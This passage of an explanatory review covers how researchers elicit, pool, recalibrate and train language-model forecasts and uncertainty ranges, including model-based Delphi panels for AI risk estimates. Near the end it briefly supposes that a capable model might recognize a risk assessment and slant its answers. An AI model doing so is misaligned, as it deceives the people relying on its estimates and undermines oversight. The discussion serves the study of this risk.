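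Part of the problem may be the wording. Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval" around figures that often come from surveys, and in survey reports that phrase refers to sampling error. A model that gave a survey's margin of error, perhaps two points either way, would be answering a reasonable reading of the question, but not the intended one. Asking for a range that the model is 95% sure contains the true figure would avoid the ambiguity.

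Conformal prediction corrected these ranges too, but it made them four to ten times as wide. Hobor and colleagues give the increase as two to five times, but their formula adds that multiple of the original width on each side of the estimate. With a multiple of 2, a range of 18 to 22% around an estimate of 20% would become 12 to 28%. A single correction for a whole set of questions also doesn't identify which ranges were too narrow, so the psychologist Jon Baron's doubt about stretching people's ranges by a fixed factor applies to models as well.

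Both studies asked models for the ends of a range at a set confidence level, the format in which people are most overconfident. Neither asked models to judge ranges supplied to them, or to choose a range and then state their confidence in it, though both changes make people less overconfident.

Human experts usually get a dossier of evidence before they answer. As a rough equivalent, Hobor and colleagues gave models web search in a small trial with 25 questions per topic. The typical error more than doubled for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rose by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, but with so few questions this could be chance. The models had to estimate statistics that Hobor and colleagues had calculated from raw data, so a search could easily have returned a similar figure for a different group or year. The organizers of an expert workshop would have checked the dossier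 for such mismatches.

### Advice written for human forecasters

In the geopolitical forecasting tournament, an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether similar advice helps models. Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 questions about future events with a plain prompt and with 37 modified ones. The table shows how some modifications changed the Brier score. Negative numbers are improvements.

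| Added to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Consider how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Take the scoring rule into account | +0.006 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

The models' average Brier score was about 0.216, so the best prompt improved it by about 6%, the low end of the range for trained people. But with 37 prompts, a few will look useful by chance. In the main analysis, only the two harmful prompts at the bottom of the table differed reliably from the plain prompt. In a second study, which also included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the two most helpful prompts, and the gain shrank to 0.004.

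The warning about overconfidence probably had no effect because the models' forecasts were already cautious, averaging only 13 points from 50% with the plain prompt. The Bayesian prompt moved them to 20 points from 50%, and accuracy got worse.

Superforecasters wrote one of the prompts in the second study. It told the model to give the odds of the event, then new odds if certain related statements were true, and finally an overall forecast. The prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023. People also find odds hard, but this prompt had five steps, so the odds may not have caused the worse score.

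Newer models may respond differently to all of this advice, but Jhang's 2026 results suggest why asking a model to calculate can help with one kind of question and hurt with another. Writing out the arithmetic nearly eliminated errors on problems that included every number needed. A question about next year's election includes none, so a model told to use Bayes' theorem has to guess the starting probability and the strength of each piece of evidence, and errors in those guesses multiply. If the starting odds are even and the model treats each of three neutral pieces of evidence as favoring the outcome by a factor of 1.5, its odds become 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and its forecast rises from 50% to 77%.

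## Remedies that combine or correct a model's answers

A researcher can also keep the question the same and pool several answers, correct them afterward, or train the model to give better ones. In the most elaborate version, *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced all the people in a Delphi study with language models, including the organizer who summarizes the answers.

### A Delphi panel made of models

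Each panel has five panelists, all running on the same model but each given a different role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. They read the same evidence, and each writes an estimate with reasons. A mediator, also a model, then summarizes the estimates and main arguments without naming the panelists. The panelists revise their estimates, and the software takes the mean or median.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since overtaken, on questions with known answers. The panels saw how often various AI agents had succeeded at three sets of hacking tasks and estimated the success rate of an agent whose result was hidden. Their estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. Always stating the overall success rate would have given a Brier score of 0.163.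 Miscalibration worsened that score by only 0.006, while the panels' ability to tell strong agents from weak ones (their resolution) improved it by 0.040.

But these tests used a single round with no mediator, so although they show that averaging five panelists works, they don't show whether the rest of the Delphi procedure helps. Placing a known agent among similar ones is also easier than estimating a risk that nobody has observed.

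For such risks, Lorenz and Fritz compared two-round panels with human experts. One comparison used the study described earlier, in which security experts estimated a criminal group's chance of creating malware with AI help. The two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one panel, while Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from the same panel. GPT-5.1 must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from the other panel. When human panels disagree this much, a model can match one of them and still be far from the truth.

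In a study of ransomware, the models' probabilities were close to the experts', but their counts were less reliable. The baseline was 10 criminal groups, and the experts' median forecast was 30 if attackers had a very capable AI model. The GPT-5.1 panel forecast 27 and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel forecast 175. In a study of melting ice sheets, both models' median forecasts of sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming were about 65 mm, roughly half the experts' 120 mm.

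The mediator could also make a panel worse. One ransomware question asked for the average ransom, by which the researchers meant the average among victims who pay. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. Four of the five panelists on each panel started from 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000, the average over all victims. On the Claude Opus 4.1 panel, the remaining panelist first answered $575,000. It then read in the summary that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, treated its own answer as an outlier, and cut it to $275,000. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and explained that the others were probably including victims who pay nothing. Experts who could talk to one another might have quickly cleared up the misunderstanding.

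### What ten copies are worth

The formula given earlier for averaging experts' correlated errors also shows how much a panel of models is worth. If the errors of n estimates have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates.

| Correlation between errors | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of 10 estimates | 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
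| Worth of 1,000 estimates | 1,000 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

Copies of one model have the same training, so they share any errors that came from it. The ransomware study allows a rough estimate of how much of the variance in answers comes from the choice of model. In the first round, different personas on the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart on average, while the same persona on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. Variance scales with the square of such differences, so the choice of model accounts for at least 1 − (2.4/4.8)², or 75%, of the variance. After mediation the gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points, and the same calculation gives 99%.

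If these shares are taken as correlations, ten personas are worth about 1.3 independent estimates before mediation and 1.0 after it. Both figures are generous because they leave out any mistakes the two models share. Human experts also share some mistakes, especially after a discussion, but those in the ransomware study disagreed more than the personas did, both before and after feedback. A panel with one run from each of several developers' models should therefore do better than a larger panel of personas, if the models are about equally good.

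Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by the disagreement between models.

### Seed questions and training data

An analyst who wants to weight several models by performance, as Cooke's method does with experts, needs seed questions whose answers the models haven't already seen. Memory can distort Cooke's calibration score in either direction. A model that partly remembers the answers can give narrow ranges around them and receive a large weight that isn't evidence of good judgment on other questions. A model that remembers 20 answers exactly, and gives each as its median, gets counts of 0, 20, 0 and 0 in the four bands, because the method counts an exact hit as falling below the median. Its calibration score is then less than one in a million.

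The safest replacement is a question that resolves after training ends. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested forecasts on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the models they used. Such questions are useful only briefly, since the next model may have been trained on the answers, and they can be used with web search only if the search is limited to older pages. They also tend to cover events that resolve within months.

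When researchers must use older questions, they can measure how much memory helps. Lorenz and Fritz asked models to state agents' scores on one hacking benchmark from memory, without showing them the other agents' results. The average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the panel test. When the panel test included only agents whose results came out after each model's cutoff, the errors rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points. Memory therefore can't explain most of the panels' accuracy.

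Questions that a model has seen may still help identify topics on which not to trust it. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to recall how 1,300 old Polymarket questions had turned out and to forecast others that were open. They matched each forecast with the ten most similar old questions. For each of the ten that a model misremembered, rather than recalled correctly with some wrong details, the squared error of its forecast was about 0.02 higher. For each one that it didn't remember at all, the increase was about a third as large. But the study measured error against market prices, and some topics may be hard both to remember and to forecast.

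### Fresh runs, many repeats and every format

Some experiments that are slow or impossible with people are easy with models. Vul and Pashler had to wait three weeks for people to partly forget their first guesses, whereas a new conversation with a model starts without its earlier answers. A researcher can also include those answers, which makes answers to related questions more consistent but can spread a mistake from one to the others.

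Each respondent in the AI Impacts survey saw only one format, but a model can answer the same question as a percentage, as odds and as a date, each time in a fresh conversation. A researcher can therefore measure the effect of format on a single model, and can detect small effects because each run costs little. If a model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, 1,000 runs in each of two formats measure the average difference between them to within about one point, though they don't show which format gives the right answer.

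A badly worded question is also easier to fix with a panel of models than with a panel of people. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the ransom question to specify victims who pay, every panelist's first estimate for the weakest AI model was within 6% of $550,000. They also gave a GPT-5.1 panel measurements of ice loss made after the original study, and its median forecasts of sea-level rise fell by 11 to 28%. A three-round Delphi study with human panelists typically takes three to four months, while the GPT-5.1 version of the malware study took five minutes and cost $1.69.

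### Averaging and recalibration

Dai and colleagues compared several ways to improve a model's written forecasts. In the table, calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Discrimination is how often an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4, calibration error | Claude Sonnet 4, discrimination | Qwen3-32B, calibration error | Qwen3-32B, discrimination |
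|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 10.4 | 72.3% | 11.1 | 66.1% |
| Average of 3 (Claude) or 10 (Qwen) forecasts | 10.0 | 73.6% | 9.7 | 70.0% |
| Platt scaling | 3.4 | 72.3% | 7.9 | 66.1% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.8 | 72.4% | 4.0 | 66.2% |
| Separate calibrator model | 2.7 | 74.2% | 4.6 | 68.6% |

Averaging mostly improved discrimination, because it removed some of the random variation between runs that scrambles the order of the forecasts. Most of the models' overconfidence remained, since it was much the same in every run.

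Platt scaling and isotonic regression, by contrast, improve calibration but hardly change discrimination. Both use past questions to learn a rule for converting stated probabilities into better ones. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. If events given 90% had happened 70% of the time, either method would turn 90% into roughly 70%. Such corrections greatly reduced the calibration error. Discrimination hardly changes because two questions with the same stated probability always get the same corrected one, and a higher forecast never ends up below a lower one.

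These rules can also fail on new kinds of questions. Dai and colleagues applied the rules they learned on Metaculus and Polymarket to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Qwen3-32B's calibration error rose from 9.7 points to 14.8 after Platt scaling and to 14.1 after isotonic regression. Cooke's method runs a similar risk if its seed questions differ from the questions the experts are meant to answer.

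The separate calibrator in the last row of the table is a language model with 1 billion parameters. It takes both the question and the forecast as input, so it can improve discrimination by correcting two 80% forecasts on different questions differently. Dai and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of past questions and the spread of human forecasts for them. On the Kalshi questions, it reduced Qwen3-32B's calibration error to 5.9 points and raised discrimination slightly, from 65.1% to 65.8%.

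None of this brought the models close to the human crowd, whose discrimination on the original questions was 95.8%. The crowd seems to have had an advantage, because the Polymarket data include prices up to the close of each market, when much of the news was already out. The models were also from 2025 or earlier.

### Repair by arbitrage

If a model's answers contradict one another, we can correct them without knowing any outcomes. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and, in another conversation, a 60% chance of not winning. Anyone who treats these as fair prices will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the candidate wins and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if not. A trader who sells both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1, making a guaranteed profit of 10 cents, which is called arbitrage.

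Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into a measure of incoherence. In their version the price moves as the trader trades, and someone who moves the probability of what actually happens from a to b earns ln(b/a) dollars. The trader looks for a coherent pair of probabilities, p for winning and 1 − p for not winning, that earns the most in the worse of the two cases:

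- If the candidate wins, the trader earns ln(p/0.5) + ln(p/0.4) = ln(p²/0.20).
- If the candidate doesn't win, the trader earns ln((1 − p)/0.5) + ln((1 − p)/0.6) = ln((1 − p)²/0.30).

The two are equal when p is about 45%, and the trader then earns one cent whatever happens. So the measure of incoherence is 0.01, and the repaired forecasts are 45% and 55%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but the trader earns nearly six cents from them. The profit is larger because raising a forecast of 1% by a few points multiplies it several times.

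Language-model forecasters that contradicted themselves less were usually more accurate. Across the models and prompts that Paleka and colleagues tested, combined incoherence on ten kinds of checks correlated with the Brier score at between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Checks on conditional probabilities were the most informative. The simple check on an event and its opposite was a poor guide to accuracy on one of the two question sets, where it correlated negatively with the Brier score.

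Repairing the forecasts was less useful. Paleka and colleagues used arbitrage to correct GPT-4o-mini's answers, which made them more coherent on the kind of check used for the repair but didn't reliably help on other kinds of checks or improve accuracy. One reason may be that the repair guarantees a better total score for the pair of forecasts, but not for the one that somebody cares about. If the candidate in the example wins, lowering 50% to 45% makes that forecast worse, and the gain comes from lowering the 60%.

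These models were from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the check on opposites more than half the time, where failing meant a contradiction at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. Potash's tests suggest that the best current models have much less inconsistency to correct. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 coherence checks on questions that resolve by 2028, for testing forecasts of events too far off to score.

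### Training with a scoring rule

A score can make people more honest only if they understand it and care about it. With a model, developers can use the score in training. The model writes a forecast for a question whose outcome the developers know, a program scores the forecast, and training makes forecasts with good scores more likely. In tests by Schoenegger and colleagues, a prompt that only told models to take the scoring rule into account did not improve their accuracy.

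Dai and colleagues tested two small models that other teams had trained this way. OpenForecaster-8B started as Qwen3-8B, and its training rewarded both correct answers and good Brier scores. Future-as-a-label-32B started as Qwen3-32B and was trained with a log score, where the penalty is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome. A judge who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.61 for reporting 70% and 1.39 for reporting 99%.

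| Model and questions | Calibration error, before training | Calibration error, after | Discrimination, before | Discrimination, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Metaculus and Polymarket | 16.4 | 8.4 | 63.3% | 66.3% |
| 8B, Kalshi | 11.6 | 9.3 | 60.9% | 63.2% |
| 32B, Metaculus and Polymarket | 11.1 | 4.6 | 66.1% | 67.7% |
| 32B, Kalshi | 9.7 | 15.9 | 65.1% | 63.8% |

On the first set of questions, training cut the calibration error by at least half and raised discrimination by 2 to 3 points. On Kalshi, the smaller model kept part of its gain in calibration, while the larger one was worse calibrated than before training. This may be because the smaller model learned from over 50,000 questions and the larger one from about 5,000, though the two also differed in size and scoring rule. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities on the training questions, but it can't guarantee that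 what the model learns from them applies to other questions.

Training and correction can also be combined. Adding the separate calibrator to the trained 32B model lowered its calibration error on the first set from 4.6 to 4.1 points and raised its discrimination from 67.7% to 69.4%.

### Priors for statistical work

Statisticians sometimes need a prior, which is a credence set before looking at the data, and getting one from experts is slow. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) instead repeatedly asked language models how strongly each factor, such as a patient's age, should affect an outcome. They centered the prior on the average answer and used the spread of the answers to set its width. Statistical methods often pull uncertain estimates toward zero to limit the effect of noise. Langseth and colleagues pulled them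 toward the models' answers instead, and used the training data to decide how strongly.

Langseth and colleagues then tested the predictions on populations that differed from the training data, such as heart patients from another study group. The priors helped on four of five datasets and reduced squared error by up to 7.9%, but only 10 of 24 results were statistically clear. For yes-or-no outcomes, the probabilities became more accurate but the ranking of cases didn't improve. A control that shuffled the priors among the factors showed that the benefit came from the information the models supplied about each factor. Some candidate priors made predictions worse, and the training data were better at ruling out the worst ones than at finding the best.

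Asking a model how uncertain it is can go badly wrong, and taking the width from repeated answers avoids having to ask. In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) had GPT-4o predict 2,096 correlations between pairs of real-world variables. When it stated a best guess and a standard deviation, the resulting 95% ranges contained the true correlation 49% of the time. The standard deviation was exactly 0.1 in 74% of cases. GPT-4o apparently treated the question as one about sampling error with 100 data points, which is about 1/√100 = 0.1 for a weak correlation. The models that Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval" may have made a similar mistake.

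Gong and Castro Fernandez did better by building the ranges from token probabilities and setting their width with 300 known correlations, much as Cooke's method uses seed questions. The new ranges contained the true correlation 89% of the time. A prior that treated every possible correlation as equally likely reached 92%, so high coverage alone isn't much of an achievement. But GPT-4o's best guesses were off by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.51 for that prior, and 79% had the right sign.

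### Whether models should replace the experts

Panels of language models could save AI risk modelers time. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, needed up to a month of part-time work from experts in both AI and cybersecurity to fill in a single risk model. They also tried five simulated experts. Compared with the human experts, the simulated ones tended to expect much less help for attackers from AI models that had mastered one hacking benchmark, because the benchmark consists only of competition puzzles.

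Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed such substitutes. Some participants doubted that simulated experts had enough evidence behind them, but interest in testing them was strong because few people know both AI and the relevant field. Jackson and colleagues also raise a circularity problem, since the systems estimating the risk are built in the same way as those that pose it. A model's estimates reflect its training data, and a more capable model might recognize that it is taking part in a risk assessment and slant its answers. Averaging answers from copies of a model wouldn't remove such a bias, because every copy would have it. Policymakers may also give less weight to a model's forecast than to a human expert's, even if the model has the better record.

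Agreement between human and model panels doesn't show that the models are good enough, because both could be wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues suggest publishing predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. Both kinds of panel could forecast the result of such an experiment, and neither could have seen it beforehand.
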